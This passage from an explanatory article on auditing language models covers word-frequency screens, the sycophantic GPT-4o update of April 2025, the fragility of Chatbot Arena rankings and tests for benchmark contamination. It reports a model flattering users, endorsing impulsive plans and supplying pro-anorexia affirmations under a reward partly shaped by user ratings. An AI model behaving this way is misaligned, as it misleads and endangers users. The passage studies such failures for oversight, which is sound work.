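| Word | Expected responses, out of 100 million | Rise | z-score | Score against all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very common word | 10,000,000 | 1% | 33 | 0.1 |
| The word in the example | 10,000 | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
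| "gremlin" | 1,000 | 52% | 16 | 4.2 |
| "goblin" | 1,000 | 175% | 55 | 10.1 |

By significance, a 1% change in a common word is a bigger discovery than the gremlins.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. For 30,000 words at 5%, it raises the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to about 4.65, so a score of 5 still passes. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the reported findings, is more lenient. *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates*, a textbook chapter, describes a study of 6,033 genes in which four pass a Bonferroni threshold at 5%, while 28 pass when the permitted false discovery rate is 10%. Both corrections protect against chance findings, so neither removes the 5% rise, which is real but unimportant.

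Word counts also violate the assumption of independence behind these tests. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, split 820 long British texts at random into two collections and compared the frequency of each word with a chi-squared test. If words occurred at random, each word's contribution to the test would average 0.5. For the ten most common words it averaged 18.76, because words cluster within texts. They also cluster within conversations. One person running a fantasy game through ChatGPT can produce hundreds of appropriate uses of "goblin", so it is safer to count users than responses. For large collections, Kilgarriff advises looking at the size of a difference, since there will nearly always be some difference.

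### Efron's empirical null

Statisticians met the same problem in genetics, where one experiment can involve thousands of tests. Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, proposed using the tests themselves to learn what an uninteresting result looks like. In theory, z-scores with no real effect behind them have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efron replaces this with an "empirical null", which an analyst fits to the data:

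1. Draw a histogram of all the z-scores and smooth it into a curve $f(z)$.
2. Fit a normal curve $f_0(z)$ to the central peak, on the assumption that nearly everything there is uninteresting.
3. For each case, compute $f_0(z)/f(z)$, the local false discovery rate. This is roughly the probability that a case with that z-score is uninteresting.
4. Report the cases where it is low, for example below 0.1.

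Efron's main example has 444 z-scores, which test whether six HIV drugs cause mutations at 74 places in the virus. The central peak had mean −0.35 and standard deviation 1.20, a seemingly small difference from the theoretical values of 0 and 1. Using the measured values instead raised the local false discovery rate at a z-score of −3 from 0.097 to 0.612, and reduced the number of cases worth reporting from 53 to 35. In a breast cancer study with 3,226 genes, the same change reduced that number from 35 to none.

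For words that normally appear in 10,000 of the 100 million responses, an ordinary drift of 10% moves the z-score by 10. The empirical null for these words therefore has a standard deviation of about 10, and the word with a z-score of 5 is unremarkable. With ten times as many responses, its z-score would grow to 16, but the null would widen by the same factor, so more data no longer makes everything a discovery. The null depends on how common the words are, so the auditor has to fit one for each frequency band or work with log changes, as the screen does.

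Scoring words by their median and MAD follows the same reasoning, but Efron warns against estimating the null from medians and quantiles, because the interesting cases distort them. If a tenth of all words rise sharply, the median is 0.14 standard deviations above the centre of the other words, and the scaled MAD is about 14% too large. "Goblin" would then score 8.7 instead of 10.1, which is good enough for a first pass. Efron's method is also meant for cases where no more than about 10% of the results are interesting.

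### What a person still has to decide

The analyst has to decide which of the words that pass a screen matter. If ChatGPT's users all start asking about an election or a new film, hundreds of words will pass any screen, and "goblin" presumably rises every Halloween. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts removes most of these changes, but misses habits that appear only in real traffic. Kobak and colleagues read all 900 words that had passed their screen in any year from 2013 to 2024 and sorted them by hand into content and style, because word frequencies don't distinguish the two. Nearly all the words from the pandemic were about content, such as "respiratory", while nearly all those from 2024 were about style. OpenAI made similar judgements about creature words, deciding that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

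Somebody also has to choose the groups. If a rise of 175% came entirely from a personality with 2.5% of the responses, the word would have become 71 times as frequent within that personality. Screening each personality separately would have found the rise sooner and pointed to its cause, but it requires more tests and produces a longer list to read.

The screen also only finds habits that have words of their own.

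### The flattering update of April 2025

A year before it explained the goblins, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update made the model flatter users. The update went out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

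OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations, including most of those for behaviour, looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that the new version "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI decided to launch it despite these impressions because the evaluations and the A/B test looked good.

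The misrouting of Claude requests was hard to detect because it barely moved the average. In the A/B test, the average was the wrong measure, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the reward that had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback probably made things worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings, so users' preference for agreeable answers could also improve its results in the test.

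### When nearly every answer moves

Suppose an auditor had been able to score flattery from 0 to 100. Before the update the median answer scores 20, with a scaled MAD of 10, and the update adds 15 points to everything. The new median is 35 and the scaled MAD is still 10. For an answer that used to score $x$, with old median $m$ and shift $c$, the distance from the median is the same as before:

$$\frac{(x+c)-(m+c)}{\text{scaled MAD}} = \frac{x-m}{\text{scaled MAD}}.$$

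The new data contain as many outliers as the old, and searching them for unusually flattering answers will find nothing new. A blunt answer that scores 10 was one scaled MAD below the old median but is 2.5 scaled MADs below the new one, so a robust detector may flag it. The median's high breakdown point does not help, because most of the answers have shifted.

The shift is easy to detect with the old answers as a reference sample. A typical new answer is only 1.5 scaled MADs from the old median, so no detector that checks answers one at a time would flag it. But if the scores are roughly normal, the average of 400 answers has a standard error of about 0.5, and a shift of 15 points is 30 times that.

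The word screen also misses a shift shared by most words, because it subtracts the median change. If the new version's answers were twice as long and nearly every word became more frequent, the scores would hardly reflect it. Efron's fitted centre also removes a common shift. An auditor should therefore look at the median change before subtracting it.

The reference has to predate the drift. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. If each had added three points of flattery, comparing every version with the one before might never have worried anyone, while a comparison with the original would have shown the full 15 points. Biomedical writing has also drifted. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) finds an excess of words typical of language models in 89% of open-access papers by the end of 2025. Anyone who used those papers as the reference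 would find nothing odd about "delves". Kobak and colleagues based their predictions on 2021 and 2022 and left out 2023 in case language models had already affected it.

Comparing a model with an older version can only show that its behavior has changed, and the older version may have flattered users too. An external standard avoids this problem. For example, Zhao and colleagues give a model incorrect solutions from users and count how often it confirms them, which should be zero regardless of how earlier versions behaved.

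Somebody has to think of flattery before running such a test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for changes that nobody has named. They give two versions of a model the same prompts, and a third model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes the difference in a sentence. Another model then uses that sentence to score fresh answers without being told which version wrote them. They keep only descriptions that separate the two versions, holding the false discovery rate at 5%. When they told one version to adopt one of 36 personalities, at least one description in every run identified that personality.

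The method would probably have detected GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in a great many answers. It would probably have missed the goblins, since a word that occurs in one answer in 1,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing among 20 answers. Similar methods ran into this limit in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini but missed a hidden assumption trained into another model, because it rarely showed in the 1,000 prompts used.

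Even an accurate description of a change may not show that it is a problem. The release notes could have accurately described the GPT-4o update as "warmer and more encouraging" and presented this as an improvement. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch based on its testers' impressions, even when the A/B test looks good.

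## Two votes that change the top of Chatbot Arena

OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update depended partly on which answers users liked. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by such preferences. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in its first nine months. It has since become a company, Arena, and developers use its rankings to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

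### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins is a poor measure because it ignores the strength of the opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each language model $i$ a score $\theta_i$. The probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

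Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. With a gap of 1, the stronger model has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2.2, it has a 90% chance. Arena chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable and sorts the models by score.

### Finding the votes that matter most

To learn whether a ranking depends on a few votes, an auditor could remove every possible small group and fit the scores again each time. This quickly becomes impossible. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that testing every group of four in a data set of 400 takes over a billion analyses, or 33 years at one second each. They use Hampel's influence function to find a promising group directly. For the gap between a leader A and a runner-up B, the method has four steps:

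1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Compute each vote's influence on the gap $\theta_A-\theta_B$.
3. Sort the votes by influence and drop those that support A's lead most, until their influences add up to more than the gap.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether B is now ahead.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the influence of vote $n$ is

$$\psi_n = (e_A-e_B)^T\,(X^TVX)^{-1}\,x_n\,(y_n-p_n).$$

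Here $y_n$ is 1 if the first model in the pair won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is the probability of a win predicted from the scores. Row $x_n$ of $X$ has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, and $V$ is a diagonal matrix of the values $p_n(1-p_n)$. The factor $e_A-e_B$ selects the gap between the scores of A and B. Since the predictions depend only on differences between scores, the analyst fixes one model's score at zero, which makes $X^\top V X$ invertible.

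The last factor, $y_n-p_n$, measures how surprising the vote is. If the scores imply a 95% chance of a win, this factor is 0.05 for a win and −0.95 for a loss, so upsets have far more influence than expected results.

Suppose models A and B have each played 200 matches against a weak model C and none against each other. A won 190 and B won 189. With C's score set to zero, each model's score is the logarithm of its win-to-loss ratio, so A has $\log(190/10) = 2.944$ and B has $\log(189/11) = 2.844$, a gap of 0.101.

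| Vote | Number of votes | Estimated change in the gap from dropping one |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 190 | −0.005 |
| C beats A | 10 | +0.100 |
| B beats C | 189 | +0.005 |
| C beats B | 11 | −0.091 |

Dropping two of B's losses should lower the gap by 0.182, to −0.081. Refitting without those votes gives a gap of −0.100, so removing 2 of the 400 votes puts B in first place. An auditor who dropped A's wins instead would have to remove 19 to get the same result.

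Broderick and colleagues developed the method for economics. In a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, dropping one household changed the estimated effect on business profits from a loss to a gain. Dropping 15 made the gain statistically significant. In a study of cash payments, they found that trimming outliers from the outcome data did not necessarily reduce this sensitivity.

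### Two votes in 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, August 2025) applied the method to data sets released by Chatbot Arena and its sister sites. The table gives figures from a later revision of the study. All the data are historical, and the main set dates from when two versions of GPT-4 were in the lead, so the results don't describe the present leaderboard.

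| Data set | Votes or games | Dropped to change first place | Share | Dropped to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% | 29 |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | not reported |
| Chatbot Arena, with a language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
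| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, with human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The last column uses ranks that allow for uncertainty. Huang and colleagues fitted the scores to many random resamples of the votes (the bootstrap) to get a confidence interval for each model. One model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place. The top group changes when any model joins or leaves it. In Chatbot Arena, dropping 29 votes let another model join, a smaller change than replacing the leader.

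Dropping one vote also swapped the models in 10th and 11th place in Chatbot Arena, and dropping a different one swapped those in 20th and 21st.

In both votes that decided first place, the runner-up, GPT-4-0125-preview, lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off mid-sentence. The other asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B made up mostly of general AI applications. Without these two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview overtook GPT-4-1106-preview.

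Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Broderick, who co-wrote the Arena study, suggests that the users may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention, though nobody can know.

The Bradley-Terry fit uses only the names of the two models and the result, so any vote for Vicuna-13b over GPT-4-0125-preview had the same influence as the two that were dropped, however sensible it was. GPT-4-1106-preview presumably had unlucky losses too, but the method leaves those in because dropping them would have widened its lead. The change in first place therefore does not show that two bad votes had kept out the rightful winner.

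### Why influence works better here than in a neural network

Influence estimates often fail to predict the result of retraining a deep network. The Bradley-Terry model is a much easier case because it has only a few dozen parameters and a convex loss with a single minimum. Estimating influence requires inverting a matrix with only one row per ranked model. Fitting twice to the same votes gives the same scores, so random variation doesn't hide the effect of dropping a vote.

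Refitting the scores also takes little computing time. Huang and colleagues checked about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer, and *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking code, can fit the scores in a few lines of code. An auditor can therefore use influence only to choose the votes, then refit the scores to get the result. In all nine data sets that Huang and colleagues tested, refitting confirmed the change in first place.

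Because of this last step, the test cannot produce false positives. Anyone with the data can remove the two votes and see the order change. But the test can miss fragility, because it adds up the influences of single votes, and a group of votes can have a large combined effect even when no single vote has much influence. The 250 poisoned documents caused the same problem for influence functions.

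The numbers in the table are therefore upper limits. In Webdev Arena, the leader's interval did not overlap any other model's, and the search dropped 160 votes before another model joined the leader. But dropping 18 votes was enough to put the second model ahead, so their intervals must have overlapped by then.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust than Chatbot Arena because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. But MT-bench's top model also had a bigger lead. In the first version of the study, which left out ties, the top model won 63% of its matches against the runner-up in MT-bench and 55% in Chatbot Arena. The data don't show how much of the difference in robustness came from the experts.

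### A near tie or a fragile ranking

A near tie is fragile by construction, so the test may only be rediscovering small gaps. For the two GPT-4 versions, this objection is right. The squared influences of all the votes add up to roughly the squared standard error of the gap. It follows that a set $S$ of $k$ votes can move the gap, to a first approximation, by at most

$$\sum_{n\in S}|\psi_n| \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\sum_n \psi_n^2} \;\approx\; \sqrt{k}\times\text{standard error}.$$

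Removing two votes can therefore close a gap of at most about 1.4 standard errors. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level requires a gap of nearly 2, so any two models that switch ranks when two votes are removed were already statistically tied.

The actual gap was probably far smaller. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader changed in 23 of them. Removing 1% at random typically moves the gap by a tenth of a standard error, so 23 changes imply a gap of about 0.07 standard errors. The treatment of ties also seems to have affected which model led. The revised study follows Arena in counting a win as two wins and a tie as one win for each side. In the first version, which left out ties, GPT-4-0125-preview was already in the lead, and the test had to drop 9 of 39,716 votes to displace it from first place.

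The objection is weaker for Webdev Arena, where the leader was significantly ahead by its confidence interval, but removing 18 of 10,501 votes still moved it out of first place. Chatbot Arena also remained sensitive without its closest contest. After Huang and colleagues deleted every match involving the second-placed model, dropping 38 votes changed the leader. After they deleted every match involving the second- to fifth-placed models, dropping 63 votes changed it.

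A confidence interval estimates how much the scores would vary if Arena drew a new random sample of votes from the same population. It normally treats the votes as independent, though one person can cast many of them. The dropping test checks whether the conclusion depends on a few of the votes already cast. That matters to a company choosing a model, because its own questions will not be a random sample of Arena's. If a handful of unusual votes decided the order, a slightly different mix of users could reverse it.

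More data does not remove this sensitivity. If A and B in the example had each played ten times as many matches with the same win rates, the auditor would have to drop 11 of B's losses instead of 2. The number grows, but the share stays about the same. For poisoned documents, Souly and colleagues found that the number stayed constant as the data grew, so the share shrank.

This also makes a fixed threshold very strict for large data sets. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if dropping under 1% of the data changes it. If influences were normally distributed, dropping the most influential 1% of 57,477 votes would move a gap by about 6.4 standard errors. Few people would call a lead of six standard errors doubtful unless they had reason to think the sample was biased. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating results that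 fail the test as less likely to apply to a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them.

A later data set had a clearer leader. In about 140,000 votes that LMArena released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 26 points ahead of the next model, an earlier preview of the same model, on Arena's rescaled scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the lead is about three standard errors, and by the $\sqrt{k}$ limit, changing the leader would require removing at least nine votes. Nine is still a tiny share of 140,000, but the true number could be much higher.

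### What Arena has changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which runs to 26 October 2026, contains no reply to Huang and colleagues, but several of its entries are relevant to the problem. In July 2025, just before the study appeared, the company limited how often the same prompt could count. It also gave more weight to pairs of models that had been compared less often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In May 2026 it added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct two biases it had found in a new source of votes, one of which favoured the answer on the left.

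In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. Such votes are contamination in Huber's sense. If a tenth of all voters choose by coin toss, a model that would otherwise win 90% of its matches wins only 86%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8. Two models with the same opponents should keep their order, but all gaps shrink, so near ties become more common.

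Filtering out suspicious users probably would not have removed the two votes for weak models. Chiang and colleagues described an early test that compares each of a user's votes with past votes on the same pair of models and combines the p-values. If Vicuna-13b had won a tenth of its past matches against GPT-4, one more win would have a p-value of about 0.1, so a user has to cast many odd votes before the combined evidence is strong. Deleting individual upsets would be worse. Weak models sometimes give the better answer, and a ranking without those votes would exaggerate the strong models' lead.

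Min, Pang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings. The dropping test only removes votes, so a ranking that passes it may still be open to an attacker who adds them.

In November 2025, Arena stopped showing ties in its rank column, which affects how people read a near tie more than any of its other changes. Each model now has a unique rank and, beside it, a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. Under this system, the two GPT-4 versions would have appeared first and second, with overlapping spreads. Arena wrote in reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that identical copies of a model get scores within a reasonable confidence interval of each other, but the new rank column would still place one copy above the other.

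## Testing whether a model has seen a benchmark

Scores on a benchmark with fixed questions and known answers don't depend on who votes, but a model may have seen the questions in training. This benchmark exposure raises the model's score because it can recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model would normally get 60% of the questions right but gets 95% of those it has seen. If it has seen a tenth of the benchmark, its score rises by $0.1 \times 35 = 3.5$ percentage points.

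*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how training on benchmarks changed the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on 15,000 ordinary examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. After training on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of the benchmarks themselves, it averaged 53.3%. Its score on the AIME 2025 competition, one of the six, rose from 21.7% to 40%, so it still got most of those questions wrong after training on three copies of them.

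Exposure seems to distort rankings much less than scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that training on test questions added about 19 percentage points to accuracy. But when it ranked 47 public models on paraphrased questions, their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.997), probably because exposure had inflated most of the scores by similar amounts.

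### Likelihood and recitation

The simplest detectors check whether the model gives a question's text an unusually high probability. A high probability on one question is weak evidence that the model has seen it, because some text is easy to predict either way. Some detectors correct for this by comparing the probability with how far a compression program can shrink the text. Others use only the least probable tokens, since text the model has trained on contains fewer tokens to which it gives a very low probability.

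Elicited recall is more direct. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it writes out the rest word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) showed four public base models a few items from each of 20 benchmarks. Some of the models then wrote out other items from the same benchmark, including the answer options and answers, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the benchmark before. But a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it, so a failure to recite is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it.

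*Benchleaking* proposes recomputing a model's score with every recited item marked wrong. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and recites 100 of those, its score falls from 80% to 70%. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved many of the 100 without having seen them. Removing the 100 from the test instead gives 700 out of 900, or 78%, but that may also be too low. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that easy questions are more likely to appear verbatim in training data, so the remaining questions may be harder than the original set.

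### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for exposure that needs no separate reference sample. Public benchmarks are files that list questions in a particular order. If that order is random and the model has never seen the file, that order is no more likely than any other to get a high probability from the model. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

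The basic test computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more probable than the published order}}{m+1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, the published order of an unseen file has a one in 100 chance of coming first. The p-value can never be lower than that, however strongly the model prefers the published order, and reaching $10^{-11}$ would take about a hundred billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into 50 pieces. For each piece they compute

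$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order}),$$

and use a t-test to check whether the average of the 50 differences is above zero. A small but consistent preference then gives a very low p-value.

To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below $10^{-10}$, and missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. The missed cases may be the least harmful, since earlier work found that a single copy barely affects benchmark scores.

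Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of exposure. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, but across about 30 tests there is a 3% chance of at least one result that low by luck. Based on the earlier experiment, they concluded that the models had probably not seen most of these test sets more than two to ten times. This assumes that the public models memorise the order of questions about as well as the trial model did.

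The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random. MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice tests, seems to include at least 14 files with a meaningful order. Oren and colleagues excluded these files because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them, such as one trained only on medical papers. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The test did not flag the base version of Gemma, which is some evidence that non-random file order alone did not cause the flags. The test also can't detect questions that were paraphrased or reordered in the training data.

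### How many questions an audit needs

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how small an exposed fraction an audit can find. Each question gives the auditor one observation, such as the probability of its text. The observations follow Huber's mixture, with a distribution $P_0$ for unseen questions, $P_1$ for seen ones, and the exposed fraction $\alpha$ in place of $\epsilon$:

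$$Q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)P_0 + \alpha P_1.$$

Suppose a detector gives each question a score and the auditor averages the scores of $m$ questions. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean scores of seen and unseen questions, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation among unseen ones. Exposure moves the average by $\alpha\Delta$, and chance moves it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The ratio of the two is

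$$\alpha\, e\, \sqrt{m}, \qquad e = \frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}.$$

Shihab and colleagues call $e$ the detector's efficacy. For 80% power at the 5% level the ratio has to reach 2.486, so

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2.$$

An efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 for a single question if the scores are normal with equal spread. This efficacy is realistic for some benchmarks. Shihab and colleagues measured efficacies of 0.46 to 0.59 in small models that had trained on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, four times each. At an efficacy of 0.5, the audit needs 25 questions if the model has seen the whole benchmark, about 2,470 if it has seen a tenth, and about 247,000 if it has seen 1%.

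Sample sizes for detecting faults in the Claude service followed the same square law, but there an auditor could send more requests. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions, and asking the same one a hundred times doesn't help much because the model has either seen it or not. The table therefore gives the smallest exposed fraction that an audit can detect with 80% power for a given number of questions.

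| Efficacy | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 25% | 8% | 3.5% |

A better use of the same observations might do better than an average, so Shihab and colleagues also prove a limit for every possible test. It depends on the separability $\rho$, defined by

$$\rho^2 = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{P_1(Y)}{P_0(Y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

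Separability is zero if seen and unseen questions give the same observations. It is large if seen questions often give observations that are rare for unseen ones, and it is never smaller than the efficacy. At the 5% level, no test can have power above

$$0.05 + \tfrac12\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m - 1}.$$

If scores are normal and exposure shifts them by half a standard deviation, $\rho$ is 0.53. With 1,000 questions, 1% of them exposed, the limit is below 14%. A different statistic cannot raise this limit, so the auditor needs more questions or a different kind of observation.

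Recitation is a different kind of observation because a single case can settle whether a model has seen the benchmark. If the model writes out an entire question that it could not otherwise have produced, $\rho$ is effectively infinite. Counting stray Thai characters in Claude's answers was efficient for much the same reason.

### When only a few questions stand out

Shihab and colleagues don't present this limit as new mathematics. In the 1990s, Yuri Ingster worked out when a test can detect a small group of shifted values among many normal ones. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), Donoho and Jin then found a practical test that, in very large samples, works wherever detection is possible.

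They took the idea from a story that Tukey told his students. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprisingly high. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level $t$ up to some maximum and keep the largest excess:

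$$HC = \max_{t}\ \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(\text{share of tests significant at } t - t\big)}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}.$$

Their theory describes a fraction $\epsilon = n^{-\beta}$ of the values shifted by $\mu = \sqrt{2r\log n}$ standard deviations. For $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible in very large samples only if

$$r > \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \beta > \tfrac34.\end{cases}$$

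When $\beta$ is above 1/2, fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ values are shifted, too few to move the average noticeably. When $r$ is below 1, a typical shifted value is smaller than the largest unshifted one. If both conditions hold, neither the average nor a search for outliers is reliable, but a test that counts moderately high values may still work.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and 40 of them have scores shifted by 2.5 standard deviations because the model has seen them. At the 5% level, a test of the average has 26% power, and a test of the highest score alone has about 68%. Counting the scores above 3 raises power to about 87%, since an auditor would expect 13.5 such scores without exposure and about 26 with it. Higher criticism has somewhat less power than this because it searches over many cut-offs, but the auditor doesn't have to choose one in advance. For weaker shifts, Donoho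 and Jin found that the best cut-off is about twice the shift, because as the cut-off rises, the number of unseen questions above it falls faster than the number of seen ones.

For normal scores with a shift of $\mu$, the separability is $\rho = \sqrt{e^{\mu^2}-1}$. A shift of 2.5 gives a separability of about 23, so averaging discards most of the information. A shift of 0.5 gives 0.53, barely above the efficacy of 0.5, so averaging is close to the best an auditor can do. Higher criticism therefore helps if the model has learned a few questions very well, but it would hardly reduce the 2,470 questions needed in the earlier example.

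### Where the formula failed

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on small models, and it did badly. They used 12 combinations of a model and a text source. For each, they split 1,400 passages at random into two halves and trained the model further on one of them. Nine combinations passed their checks, one of which was that a classifier reading only the text could not tell the halves apart. They then built audits in which the model had seen 20% of the passages, using the number of passages the formula prescribed for 80% power. The actual power ranged from 1% to 74% and was clearly below 80% in all nine.

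These models had learned the passages well, so the formula gave sample sizes of only 14 to 72 passages. Samples that small fit the normal curve poorly, and the test itself was conservative, though Shihab and colleagues did not establish how much each factor contributed. They got better results by simulating the actual test on scores from known seen and unseen passages. In eight of nine cases, the simulation gave sample sizes with 79% to 92% power. In the ninth, it returned no sample size, while the formula's 22 passages had achieved 1% power.

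The approximation should be better at 2,470 questions than at 22. In another experiment, the formula gave 208 to 371 questions, within a factor of two of the number needed. But the formula also assumes that the auditor knows exactly how unseen questions score, so 2,470 is better read as a minimum. An auditor who has to estimate this from 250 unseen questions can't detect less than about 31% exposure at an efficacy of 0.5, even with an unlimited benchmark.

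Shihab and colleagues also designed a guaranteed lower bound on the exposed fraction, which would let an auditor state, for example, that a model had seen at least 5% of a benchmark. In audits of 512 items the bound was always zero, which is true of any model and so gives the auditor no information. To certify exposure of 10% to 20%, the method would need roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

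A badly matched reference sample is a bigger problem than a small one. In six earlier experiments, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier given only the texts, without access to the model, could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. A detector could therefore score very well in those experiments without measuring whether the model had seen the texts.

The detector's score also depends on the form in which the model saw the questions. Shihab and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on SQuAD questions, using four copies of each, and compared it with a model trained the same way without them. Exact copies raised the score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70, and copies with the words shuffled by 0.44. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect. By the formula, an audit for paraphrases needs about twice as many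 questions as one for exact copies.

### Three detectors on 25 models

These problems also appear in audits of larger models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three detectors on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Of the 335 results that could be checked against what the models had trained on, only 201 (60%) were correct. The rest were wrong or inconclusive.

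The first detector, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several likelihood scores and uses a t-test to compare the suspect texts with texts the model hasn't seen. When both came from the same source, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. With real benchmarks, Zarzecki and colleagues compared the published training questions with the test questions. For OLMo 2, a model with public training data, the detector correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also flagged those of MMLU and DROP at all three model sizes, though OLMo 2 had not trained on them. These false positives probably arose because the training and test questions differ in style or difficulty. The detector also missed the MedQA training questions in all seven medical models, although every one had trained on them.

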